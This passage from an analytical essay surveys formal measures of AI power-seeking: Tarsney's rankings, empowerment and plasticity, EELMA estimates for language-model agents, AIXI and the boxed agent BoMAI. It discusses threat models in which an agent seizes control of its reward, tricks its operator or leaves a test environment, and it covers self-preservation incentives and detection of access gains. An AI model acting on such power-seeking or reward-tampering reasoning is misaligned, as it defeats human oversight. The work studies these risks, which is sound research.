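This answers the charge of tautology, but the examples work only if they are idealised, as Tarsney acknowledges. A robot that is on but idle still uses electricity and may alarm its owner, so staying on doesn't offer quite the same future as being off. He grants that nearly every real choice rules out something that another would allow, so options related by inclusion or interiority are rare at best. In Gallow's roulette game, for example, playing leads to more choices but gives up the certainty of survival. Predicting what an AI system will do requires showing that its actual options are related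 in one of these ways, which is the difficult step, and the theorems don't show this.

### Near-absolute power

The gaps in the ranking matter less if one option gives the agent almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery over outcomes, so no expected-utility maximiser could do better with any other option. Absolute power is probably unattainable, especially if the outcomes are very finely divided. But expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

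Suppose a third option in the four-outcome example, near-absolute power, lets the agent give any one outcome a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Every lottery in the raising option lies in the interior of the set of lotteries this option offers, so every agent with any preferences prefers near-absolute power to raising. Removal still isn't ranked below near-absolute power, because removal can make an outcome impossible. An agent that dislikes one outcome gets 1 from removal and 0.99 from near-absolute power. That agent gives up only 0.01 by choosing near-absolute power, whereas an agent that likes only one outcome goes from 1/3 to 0.97.

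Agents may also take large risks for this much control. If the alternative is a 1/4 chance of each outcome, an agent that likes only one outcome would accept up to a 75% risk of a worthless outcome for a chance at absolute power. An agent that dislikes only one outcome would accept a risk of up to 25%.

An agent can gain such power without taking it from anyone else. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. In a world with many strong agents, where none can realistically gain near-absolute power and trying to gain power is risky, he thinks convergence may be of little use in predicting what an AI system would do. But if a system had a good chance of gaining near-absolute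 power, most goals would give it reason to try, unless it already expected to do very well without that power or the attempt would have serious downsides.

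## Empowerment: counting influence in bits

Unlike POWER, the counting theorems and Tarsney's rankings, empowerment requires no assumption about which goals an agent might have. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to its later states or observations, so calculating it requires only a model of how the environment responds to those actions.

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that any animal or robot could use to decide which situations to prefer. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, and they thought all three give their owners more options. They also drew on the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to value having many legal moves.

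### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose a robot has two buttons. The first turns a lamp on and the second turns it off. If the robot picks a button by tossing a coin, someone who sees only the lamp learns which button it pressed, and that is one bit of information. If the lamp ignores the buttons, the observer learns nothing. If the lamp obeys nine times out of ten, the observer learns about 0.53 bits. The general formula for the *mutual information* between an action A and a later sensor reading S is

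I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions and readings. The fraction compares how likely a reading is after a particular action with how likely it is overall. If the action makes no difference, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0.

Mutual information depends on how often the robot takes each action. A robot that always presses the first button transmits nothing, although it could have. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can achieve, and Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the sensor reading just after it:

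E = max I(Aⁿ; S) over all probability distributions on the sequences Aⁿ

When actions have deterministic results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Once the robot has switched itself off, it has one possible future, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In the hall, where it can choose among three rooms, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Doubling the number of rooms always adds one bit, whereas POWER with uniform rewards barely changes once there are many rooms.

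Empowerment also remains useful when small irregularities prevent the theorems about copies from applying. If one attempt in a hundred to enter a room leads to the wrong room, empowerment in the hall falls only from 1.58 bits to about 1.49.

### Boxes, seen and unseen

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (also 2005), computed the measure on an infinite grid. The agent can move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it stands.

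They then put a box on the grid. A box that can't move blocks some paths, and empowerment next to it drops to as little as 5.86 bits, which corresponds to 58 reachable cells. If the agent can push the box and the sensor also reports where the box is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. If the sensor doesn't report the box, the pushable box makes no difference and empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere.

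So changing the sensor added nearly two bits, though the world and the agent's body stayed the same. POWER also depends on the encoding, but in its case the right encoding was a matter for argument. Klyubin and colleagues chose theirs on principle, because they wanted to measure control that an agent has *and perceives*. Their example in the first paper is a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, even indirectly, you have no empowerment over that neuron.

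This makes sense as a guide for the agent, which can't make deliberate use of effects it never detects, but it is a poor choice for anyone worried about what the agent does to other people. A sales chatbot might ruin a customer with one message, but if the chatbot never receives any text about the ruin, the message adds nothing to its empowerment. An overseer could instead calculate the capacity from the chatbot's actions to the overseer's own observations, but would then have to decide what to observe.

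Empowerment conveniently needs no special rule for death. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a predator by assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead. Its empowerment is then zero, so an agent that tries to keep its empowerment high will avoid being eaten. They summarise the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

### Feedback, and a definition for any environment

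The original definition has the agent commit to a sequence of actions before it starts. Suppose a light shows which of two doors leads to a working switch. An agent that commits in advance will sometimes pick the wrong door, while one that looks at the light first can always get to the switch. The definition therefore understates what an agent can do when it acts on what it observes.

Letting the agent react creates another problem, because ordinary mutual information has no direction. Imagine a robot that raises its arm whenever a lamp has just flickered at random. Its actions and its observations are closely related, but the lamp is influencing the robot and the robot has no influence on the lamp. Philippe Capdepuy dealt with this in his 2011 doctoral thesis by using *directed information*, which adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond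 what the earlier observations already revealed:

I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

For the robot with the flickering lamp, every term is zero.

Capdepuy's version starts at the beginning of time and uses action and observation sequences of equal length. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, removed both restrictions. Their definition takes a window of actions, from step a to step b, and a window of observations, from step c to step d. The empowerment of a set of possible agents Λ in an environment e is

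max over λ in Λ of Σ I( A[a : min(b, i)] ; O[i] | A[1 : a−1], O[1 : i−1] )

with i running from the later of a and c up to d. Everything that happened before the action window appears after the vertical bar, so that an earlier action that caused both a later action and a later observation doesn't pass for influence.

The assumptions are very light. There must be at least two actions and two observations, finitely many of each, and the agent and environment must exchange them in discrete steps. There are no states, no rewards and no Markov property, so the definition covers every history-based environment with a finite interface. It even handles the door whose buzzer responds to prime numbers of presses. After three presses, pressing or not pressing leaves the door shut, and one-step empowerment is 0 bits. After four, a press would open it, and the figure is 1 bit. (To get values like these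 for particular situations, one has to fix the history. Otherwise the formula averages over the pasts that the agent might have produced.)

Abel and colleagues prove that their definition includes Capdepuy's as a special case, and also Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 definition if the agents commit to their actions in advance. The proof for the 2005 definition uses the whole sequence of observations, while the main version of that definition uses only the last one, which can give a different value. For example, a robot that sets a lamp twice controls 1 bit of the last observation but 2 bits of the sequence. The discrepancy is minor because Klyubin and colleagues mentioned that the sequence could be used instead.

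Empowerment is the most encouraging definition so far for measuring power outside toy environments. But it only measures power, and neither the definition nor the theorems about it imply that agents with many different goals tend to seek high empowerment, which is what Turner and Tarsney were trying to prove about their own measures.

### Plasticity

The theorems in the 2025 paper are mostly about *plasticity*, a companion quantity to empowerment. An agent's plasticity is the directed information from its observations to its actions, or roughly how much the world can change what the agent does. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent turns histories into actions and an environment turns histories into observations, so mathematically they are the same kind of object with actions and observations swapped. An agent's empowerment therefore equals the environment's plasticity, and the agent's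 plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. In an environment that ignores what agents do, every agent has zero empowerment.

They illustrate this with two poker players, each of whom is the other's environment. A player with more chips can make a wider range of bets, which raises that player's empowerment. The opponent's plasticity rises with it, because the opponent has more to react to.

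Another theorem limits the sum of empowerment and plasticity for a given agent and environment, when both are measured over the same windows. The sum can't exceed the most information that either window could hold, which is its number of steps times the logarithm of the number of available symbols. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, the limit is 10 bits. (The paper prints the window lengths as b − a and d − c, which would make the limit zero for a single step, so the count has to include both end points.) The paper gives the example of a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the light follows a random coin whatever the mouse does, and in the last the lever controls it completely. The mouse can learn most from the light in the first room and has most control over it in the last.

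Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, took the first step towards computing policies that maximise this quantity. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as an immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the next situation, and researchers already had one for empowerment. If the agent took action a in state s, then arrives in s′ and takes a′, the equation for plasticity is

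V(s, a) = max over π of E[ log ( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γV(s′, a′) ]

The term q is the probability of a′ before anyone knows the next state. The payoff is large when seeing the new state makes the agent's next action much easier to predict. Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that repeated updating converges to it, because each update shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous size. They also show that at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

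All this is done in a finite MDP with known transition probabilities. The choices for different next states affect one another through q, so a direct search must try every combination. With four actions and fifteen possible next states, that is over a billion combinations for each state-action pair, and Lucas and Precup use dynamic programming to discard most of them. Their largest test is a gridworld with 35 cells. In one room the agent moves at random whatever it does, and in the other it controls where it goes. The agent that maximises plasticity heads for the random room. In a test with two states, the best policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. Lucas and Precup acknowledge that their equation doesn't quite match the definition, since policies with the same value under the equation differed in total plasticity.

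The definition thus covers almost any environment, but its first optimisation algorithm works on the same kind of table as Turner's first theorems.

### What an agent could control, thinks it controls and does control

Empowerment is calculated from the probability of each observation given each action. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the result *objective* empowerment if the probabilities are those of the real environment, and *subjective* empowerment if they are the agent's beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes a disconnected switch controls a lamp has 1 bit of subjective empowerment over the lamp and no objective empowerment over it.

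Their worked example is a T-shaped maze. Cheese is in one arm and an electric shock is in the other, with each arrangement equally likely, and an arrow at the foot of the T points to the cheese. The agent can go left, go right or look at the arrow, but it can't leave an arm once it has entered.

At the start, going left and going right look the same to the agent, since each gives an even chance of cheese or shock. It can distinguish only two options, entering an arm or looking at the arrow, so its subjective empowerment is 1 bit. If it enters an arm, it sees the same thing forever, so its empowerment falls to 0 bits. If it looks at the arrow, its three actions lead to three different observations, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

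Looking at the arrow didn't move the cheese or the walls, so the extra 0.58 bits came entirely from knowledge. Someone who could see the cheese from above would have calculated 1.58 bits from the beginning. When the only world model available is the one the agent has learned, an overseer who computes empowerment on it gets the agent's estimate of its own power. That estimate will be too low if the agent hasn't discovered some of its options, and too high if it believes in options that don't exist. It can also jump when the agent reads a document, even though nothing outside the agent has changed.

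Wilson and colleagues would like to measure *true* empowerment, what the agent can actually do, but they say they have no working definition of it. Objective empowerment isn't enough, because channel capacity counts every sequence of actions, including ones the agent would never find. It therefore has the same problem with lottery tickets as the original version of POWER.

They also distinguish *potential* empowerment, which allows any way of choosing actions, from *actual* empowerment, which allows only the choices the agent's preferences would lead it to make. For example, a footballer in front of an open goal has more potential than actual empowerment, because they could kick the ball in many directions but, if they want to score, would only kick it into the goal.

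Actual empowerment gives strange results as a safety measure, because any deterministic agent scores 0 bits, even one that reliably takes over the world. The agent's history already fixes what it will do, so its actions carry no further information. For example, an agent in the T-maze that loves cheese always looks at the arrow and then goes to the cheese, so it always scores zero. The deterministic policy in Lucas and Precup's two-state test scored zero for the same reason.

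### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

In a small world, a standard algorithm finds the channel capacity by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities of the actions until the mutual information stops rising. This requires a table of the probability of every outcome after every action. A language model browsing the web has no such table, and counting outcomes doesn't work either, because the same situation can be worded in many ways and each wording would count as a new outcome.

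Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, introduced EELMA, a method that learns from transcripts. From each transcript it takes an observation, the action that followed and a later observation a random number of steps ahead. A language model turns these texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for different descriptions of the same situation. The method then trains two scoring networks to pick out the real later observation from among observations from other transcripts. One network uses only the starting observation, and the other also uses the action. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

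This estimates information under the agent's actual behaviour, without maximising over possible behaviours. Song and colleagues call the result *effective* empowerment. A deterministic agent with one fixed goal would again score zero. The agents in the experiments could score above zero because they had many different tasks and so acted differently in the same situation.

Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on text versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a 5×5 gridworld with boxes, where they could calculate empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. When they paraphrased the observations, the counting method's typical error was 0.302 bits in the gridworld and 0.438 bits in the puzzle, while EELMA's was 0.048 and 0.127 bits.

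Effective empowerment has been proposed as a stand-in for general capability, partly because an inequality links it to average reward. In the games, it rose and fell with performance. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Adding boxes or disks pushed it further below the channel capacity, so the agents used a smaller share of the control available in the harder games.

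The results from realistic tasks are less consistent. Song and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Empowerment and discounted reward had rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four types of site, but there was no clear relationship on the shopping site, and the correlation across all sixteen combinations of model and site was 0.39. On the Reddit site, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o completed 14%, but the estimated empowerment was 0.39 bits for o3 and 0.71 for GPT-4o. Empowerment fits discounted reward better than completion rate here, because o3 took more steps and so its reward was discounted more.

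In the experiment most relevant to power-seeking, an agent was no longer logged in automatically to a shop's administration site and had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure shows how large the method's errors can be. Most of the evidence comes from passwords, because there were too few invalid usernames for a reliable comparison.

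Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to detect when agents gain access to restricted systems, without having to list every kind of access in advance. This use is promising, and the login result supports it. But the agent had to log in to do its assigned task, so the experiment shows that the method can detect a gain in access but not whether it can distinguish an illegitimate gain from an ordinary one.

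### Eight lamps against three rooms

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally. A robot that can choose among eight settings of a lamp nobody cares about has 3 bits of empowerment. If it can instead choose which of three rooms it ends up in, it has only 1.58 bits, even if the choice of room determines whether it ever achieves anything. Klyubin and colleagues noticed this early on, observing that a species that evolved to maximise empowerment in total darkness would keep its eyes if its members could produce a flash, even a useless one.

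Dreamland, Thorstad's network of harmless internal states, affects empowerment the same way it affected POWER. A robot that can choose among five dreams has 2.32 bits of empowerment, more than it has in the hall. If the robot's useless actions while off leave three different records that it can observe, it has 1.58 bits, the same as in the hall. Wilson and colleagues ran into this problem with a standard software version of the T-maze, which also reports the agent's position and has 24 possible observations. Every action leads to different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has looked at the arrow.

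Language-model agents produce useless variety without anyone designing it. In a simulated shop's customer service, where all the models failed nearly every task, Song and colleagues found the highest empowerment in the smaller models, which invented many invalid commands and received many different error messages. On the Reddit site, the model Qwen scored high despite poor results because in 40% of its transcripts it left the simulated website for the real internet. Song and colleagues regard that score as artificially inflated. It is inflated as a measure of capability, but an overseer looking for power-seeking would very much want to know that an agent had left its test environment. The overseer could not tell from a high score alone whether the agent had done this or had only triggered a variety of error messages.

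One can in principle make POWER ignore irrelevant details by choosing a goal distribution that ignores them. The formula for empowerment has no term that could do this. Wilson and colleagues propose counting only the kinds of observation over which the agent has preferences, which would exclude the lamp for a robot that doesn't care about it. This is sensible if the preferences are known, but empowerment then loses the independence from goals that made it attractive. The proposal also ignores how strong the preferences are, so the lamp would count for its full 3 bits if the robot had even a slight preference about it.

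Leaving goals out of the formula doesn't make the ranking neutral between them either. Empowerment gives a complete ranking, so Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking is neutral between goals applies to it. In one of his examples, an agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice or make one more likely. With five outcomes, empowerment is about 0.32 bits for ruling one out and 0.19 bits for making one more likely, but an agent that likes only one outcome does better by making that outcome more likely.

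## Agents that consider every computable world

Each calculation so far has used a single model of the world. An agent that doesn't know which model is right has to weigh many. The most general version of this idea is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, so a result about power that held for AIXI would assume very little about the world.

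### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and produce percepts as output. The programs don't need states, so they cover partially observable and history-based environments.

Katayama (2019) writes out the decision rule in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*. A program l bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This *universal prior* gives some weight to every computable environment and more to those with short programs. For example, after 99 mornings of footsteps, a 40-bit program in which the owner always comes home has 32,768 (2¹⁵) times the weight of a 55-bit program in which the owner leaves for good on day 100.

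AIXI drops every program that disagrees with what it has seen. The weighted sum of the remaining programs' predictions is the *universal mixture*. To choose an action, AIXI plans to the end of its lifetime, step m, assuming that it will pick the best action at every later step. At step k it takes the action aₖ that maximises

Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽𐞥⁾

Each max is over a later action, and each sum before the bracket is over the possible percepts at one step. The last sum is over all programs q that turn the whole sequence of actions into the whole sequence of percepts.

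Suppose only two programs fit the robot's experience. In both, the hall gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The kitchen gives 0 in the 10-bit program and 1 in the 12-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The kitchen's expected reward is therefore 0.2 per step, and a robot with one step left goes to the hall. With five steps left it tries the kitchen, because one visit will reveal which program is right. Its expected total is then 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 × 0.5 = 2.6, compared with 2.5 for staying in the hall. AIXI therefore explores only when, given its prior and remaining lifetime, exploring increases its expected total reward.

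### Taking control of the reward

A person must send AIXI its rewards, and AIXI might get more reward by controlling that process than by doing what the rewards are meant to encourage. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, conclude that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power for this reason. They cite Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), a paper on agents that can alter their own inputs.

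*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives the argument in more detail. Suppose a person rewards AIXI by pressing keys on a computer. One of AIXI's programs correctly describes a world in which the reward depends on which key is pressed, so this program will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some policy would let AIXI take over the world, stop people from interfering and secure the highest reward forever, AIXI would find and follow it.

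The theorems of Turner and colleagues fix an environment and count goals, whereas this argument fixes one goal, maximum reward, and allows any computable environment. It gives no evidence about agents with other goals. The argument is also informal, and its weakest step is the assumption that the agent will learn from experience what the reward depends on. If nobody has ever tampered with the machine, "the reward is what the operator types" and "the reward is what the computer's memory contains" fit the evidence equally well, so only the agent's prior can favor one over the other.

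Whether AIXI favors its own survival also depends on a convention, in this case the range of its rewards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) allows environments in which the percepts may stop, and mentions the agent's death as one possible interpretation, though its results don't depend on that interpretation. If the percepts stop, the missing future adds nothing to the agent's expected reward. Because the paper puts rewards between 0 and 1, no future is worse than death. If rewards instead ranged from −1 to 0 and a missing future still counted as 0, no future would be better than death. Subtracting 1 from every reward wouldn't change the behavior of an agent that couldn't die, but here it reverses the drive for self-preservation.

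### An agent with no ambitions outside its room

Cohen and colleagues designed a variant of AIXI, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that is supposed to lose the incentive to take over. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives rewards. BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, with zero reward for any remaining steps, so BoMAI can't affect the outside world until that episode's rewards are settled. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from such an episode.

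That describes BoMAI's real incentives, but BoMAI plans with a world-model, which may be wrong. In each episode it uses the single most probable model, while AIXI uses the whole mixture. Cohen and colleagues therefore define ambition as a property of world-models. A world-model *models* a feature of the real world if, for every sequence of actions, the model's rewards have the same probability distribution as the feature's values. The model is *benign* if it models a feature that the current episode's actions can't influence by way of the outside world. BoMAI is unambitious if it plans with a benign model.

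For example, a model in which the reward is the number the operator types is benign. A model in which the reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell is not, because BoMAI might trick the operator into leaving the room and starting something that later changes the cell. The two models make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the cell.

BoMAI's prior is meant to favour the benign model. Each model has limited memory for use during an episode and unlimited memory for use only between episodes. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode uses up limited memory, while a benign model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. The prior multiplies a model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each cell of limited memory. Ten extra cells would make the harmful model about a thousand times less likely when β is 1/2 and ten billion times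 less likely when β is 1/10.

The safety theorem is

lim Pr( from some episode on, the most probable model is always benign ) = 1, as β → 0

It requires two main assumptions. The first is that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among those BoMAI considers. The second is that any model that predicts BoMAI's experience accurately enough but is not benign uses more of the limited memory than the true environment does. Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

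The proof combines these assumptions with the fact that BoMAI's most probable model eventually predicts the agent's experience to any required accuracy. At high enough accuracy, a model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. If the penalty on memory is severe enough, such models will probably stop being the most probable, because the true model is also a candidate and is penalized less. The most probable model will then be benign.

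The guarantee involves two limits. For any fixed β, there may be some chance that BoMAI never becomes reliably unambitious. Even if it does, the theorem doesn't bound how many episodes this takes, and BoMAI might act on a harmful model before then. For this early period, Cohen and colleagues give only a plausible informal argument that, well before BoMAI understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans there, it should learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

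The argument depends mostly on the assumption about memory, which comes close to assuming the conclusion because it means that harmful models are always larger than the true one. Cohen and colleagues compared agents for ten standard test environments and found that larger environments generally needed wider neural networks. They don't claim that this settles the matter. The comparison is also between unrelated environments, whereas the assumption is about adding an outside world to a model of the same room.

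This definition of ambition applies to any history-based world-model and doesn't require a list of outcomes, resources or possible goals. But it only classifies models as benign or not, so it doesn't measure how much power an agent seeks. It also ignores influence over the operator inside the room, and it depends on causal facts about the real world. Cohen and colleagues leave aside what the state of the real world is, and say that precisely defining even a simple feature of it would be an enormous project.

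### Does Self-AIXI maximise empowerment?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the stronger claim that universal agents seek power partly for its own sake, because improving their policies also maximises their empowerment. An agent's empowerment is the amount of information that its actions can carry to its later observations.

They start from Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through all possible plans. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, and favours the policies that have best predicted its past actions. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will behave as ζ predicts afterwards. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term that compares ζ with the optimal policy π*, so that in situation h the agent maximises

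Q(h, a) − λ ln( π*(a | h) / ζ(a | h) )

Here Q is the expected reward and λ sets the strength of the new term. The paper's abstract calls the term an established part of Self-AIXI, but the paper also states that λ = 0 gives the original rule.

Next they bring in empowerment. Let z be a series of actions that starts in situation h and ends in a later history h′. Calculating how likely each z is, given h′, can be too hard, so researchers often use an approximation, q(z | h′). The resulting quantity, *variational* empowerment, is

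E = max over q of the average of ln( q(z | h′) / p(z | h) )

where p gives the true probabilities. Adding and subtracting ln p(z | h′) splits this into two parts:

E = max over q of [ −D(p ‖ q) ] + I(z; h′)

D measures how far the approximation is from the truth, and is zero when they agree. I is the mutual information between the actions and the later history. Hayashi and Takahashi identify p(z | h′) with the optimal policy and q(z | h′) with ζ. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches the optimal policy and D shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude from this that the agent maximises empowerment.

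The split is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The maximum is over the approximation q, not over what the agent does, so a better approximation brings E closer to I without increasing I. Suppose a robot's optimal policy is to switch itself off at once. As ζ learns to predict this, D falls to zero and E reaches its maximum, but that maximum is 0 bits. The derivation gives the robot no reason to move somewhere with more options.

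Treating p(z | h′) as a policy causes another problem. It is the probability of actions given the outcome they led to, whereas a policy gives the probability of an action given the situation beforehand. For the robot that tosses a coin to choose between two lamp buttons, the button it presses has probability 1/2 beforehand and 1 once someone has seen the lamp. This gives a ratio of 2, or one bit of information. If we use the policy for both probabilities, the ratio is 1 and the calculated information is zero.

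The appendix is also inconsistent about the sign of the new term, first making λ positive and later negative. With λ = 1, an action with probability 0.8 under the optimal policy but only 0.4 under ζ loses ln 2, or about 0.69, so the rule discourages an action it is supposed to encourage.

The result is therefore a relabelling and doesn't demonstrate power-seeking. Hayashi and Takahashi also describe an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, and say that an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the region it can control better. This is true only because the example assumes that the agent seeks empowerment. They ran no experiments and describe their results as primarily conceptual.

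### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For AIXI, the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, determines the language. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. Unlike a predictor, which learns the right answer whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of the actions it took.

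One of their examples is the *indifference prior*, for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. They build a machine on which the first m bits of each program scramble the agent's first m actions. Averaged over all programs, the actions have no effect on the percepts, so every policy is optimal. Measures of power computed on this mixture are useless, because the agent's empowerment over those m steps is 0 bits and every action leaves it equally likely to achieve any goal about percepts.

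A *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. It gives a large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the chosen policy but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. It gives the ordinary mixture a small number ε times that weight. If ε is 0.1, deviating is worth at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards.

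The chosen policy could be to ask permission before every action, or to take over every computer within reach. Whether AIXI seeks power therefore depends on the choice of machine. This weakens the argument that AIXI would seize control of its rewards, because with an unlucky prior it might never try.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and few people would choose one by accident. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One suggestion is to require short translations to and from some reference machine, but then somebody must choose the reference machine. The dogmatic machine also meets this requirement fairly well in one direction, since for an ε of 0.001 it can run the reference machine's programs with only about 10 extra bits. A translation in the other direction has to include the whole chosen policy.

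Leike and Hutter draw a similar conclusion about Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This measure resembles POWER but averages over environments instead of goals. With a suitable choice of the universal Turing machine that defines the prior, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

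More exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be dangerous when mistakes are irreversible. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

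### What nobody can compute

No program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly. Katayama lists three obstacles: some candidate programs run forever without producing the next percept, there are infinitely many candidates, and the calculation uses real numbers with infinitely many digits. The variant AIXItl avoids the first two by limiting the programs' length and running time. However, bad priors can cause problems for AIXItl too, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs one that prevents it from taking any action.

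Katayama's alternative allows programs of any length but uses only languages in which every program finishes. Comparing two exactly equal values would still take forever, so he adds random digits to the prior, which makes ties between actions almost impossible. The resulting agent is computable in principle, but it considers fewer environments than AIXI.

A measure of power defined on AIXI's mixture has the same difficulties. Calculating POWER requires the best achievable value for each goal, which AIXI can't compute for its own goal. Empowerment doesn't require goals, but it requires the mixture's probabilities, which a program can only approximate from below without ever knowing how close it is.

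### Agents inside the world

AIXI is also outside the worlds it considers. It affects them only through its actions, and its planning rule assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. As a result, it can't represent someone rewriting its decision rule, although it can predict that its rewards will stop.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) put the agent inside the environment. Their worlds can run any program and follow the same local rule everywhere, as in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn black or white depending on their neighbours. The agent is a finite part of the world, with some cells for its memory and others for its inputs and outputs, so it is always smaller than its environment. They prove that if the outside world can affect the agent's memory only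 through its inputs, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one in a partially observable environment. They credit Orseau and Ring (2012) with an earlier embedded version of AIXI, which didn't deal with limited capacity.

Lewandowski and colleagues offer a possible answer to the problem of choosing a universal machine by using the environment itself as the reference machine. Its rules then determine which programs count as short. This removes the arbitrariness for someone who knows those rules, but not for an agent or overseer still trying to work out what kind of world they live in.

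Lewandowski and colleagues propose a quantity called *interactivity*, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience, and they prove that the agent's capacity limits it. Interactivity describes how the agent's behaviour develops, not how much the agent can change its surroundings, so this approach doesn't yet provide a measure of power. The modeller also has to choose which cells belong to the agent, and so must decide whether a copy elsewhere on the grid is part of it, as with the chatbot's copy on another machine.

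### Could the counting theorems cover AIXI?

Turner has remarked that someone could extend his theorems to AIXI's class of environments. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Hayashi and Takahashi do so. Formally, much of the extension already exists. Turner's theorem for histories treats complete sequences of observations as outcomes, and if AIXI has a finite lifetime and finitely many actions and percepts, each of its policies produces one lottery over such sequences. We would only have to replace AIXI's fixed goal of high reward with an arbitrary utility for each sequence.

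Drawing a conclusion is difficult because the theorem needs exact copies, which the universal mixture makes very unlikely. Even after the robot switches itself off, some programs predict that somebody will switch it on again, and others that it will see flashing lights. Every action therefore leads to a lottery that gives some probability to every possible sequence. These probabilities depend on the lengths of countless programs, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

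One could instead apply the theorem to each computable environment separately and add up the weights of those in which the theorem favours staying on. This total would be well defined for a given universal machine, but it could be almost anything between 0 and 1 depending on the machine chosen. Tarsney's interiority relation may suit the mixture better than a gridworld, because the mixture makes no outcome certain or impossible. Someone would still have to show that the relation holds between two particular actions, using probabilities that no program can calculate exactly.

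## Measures built into an agent's objective

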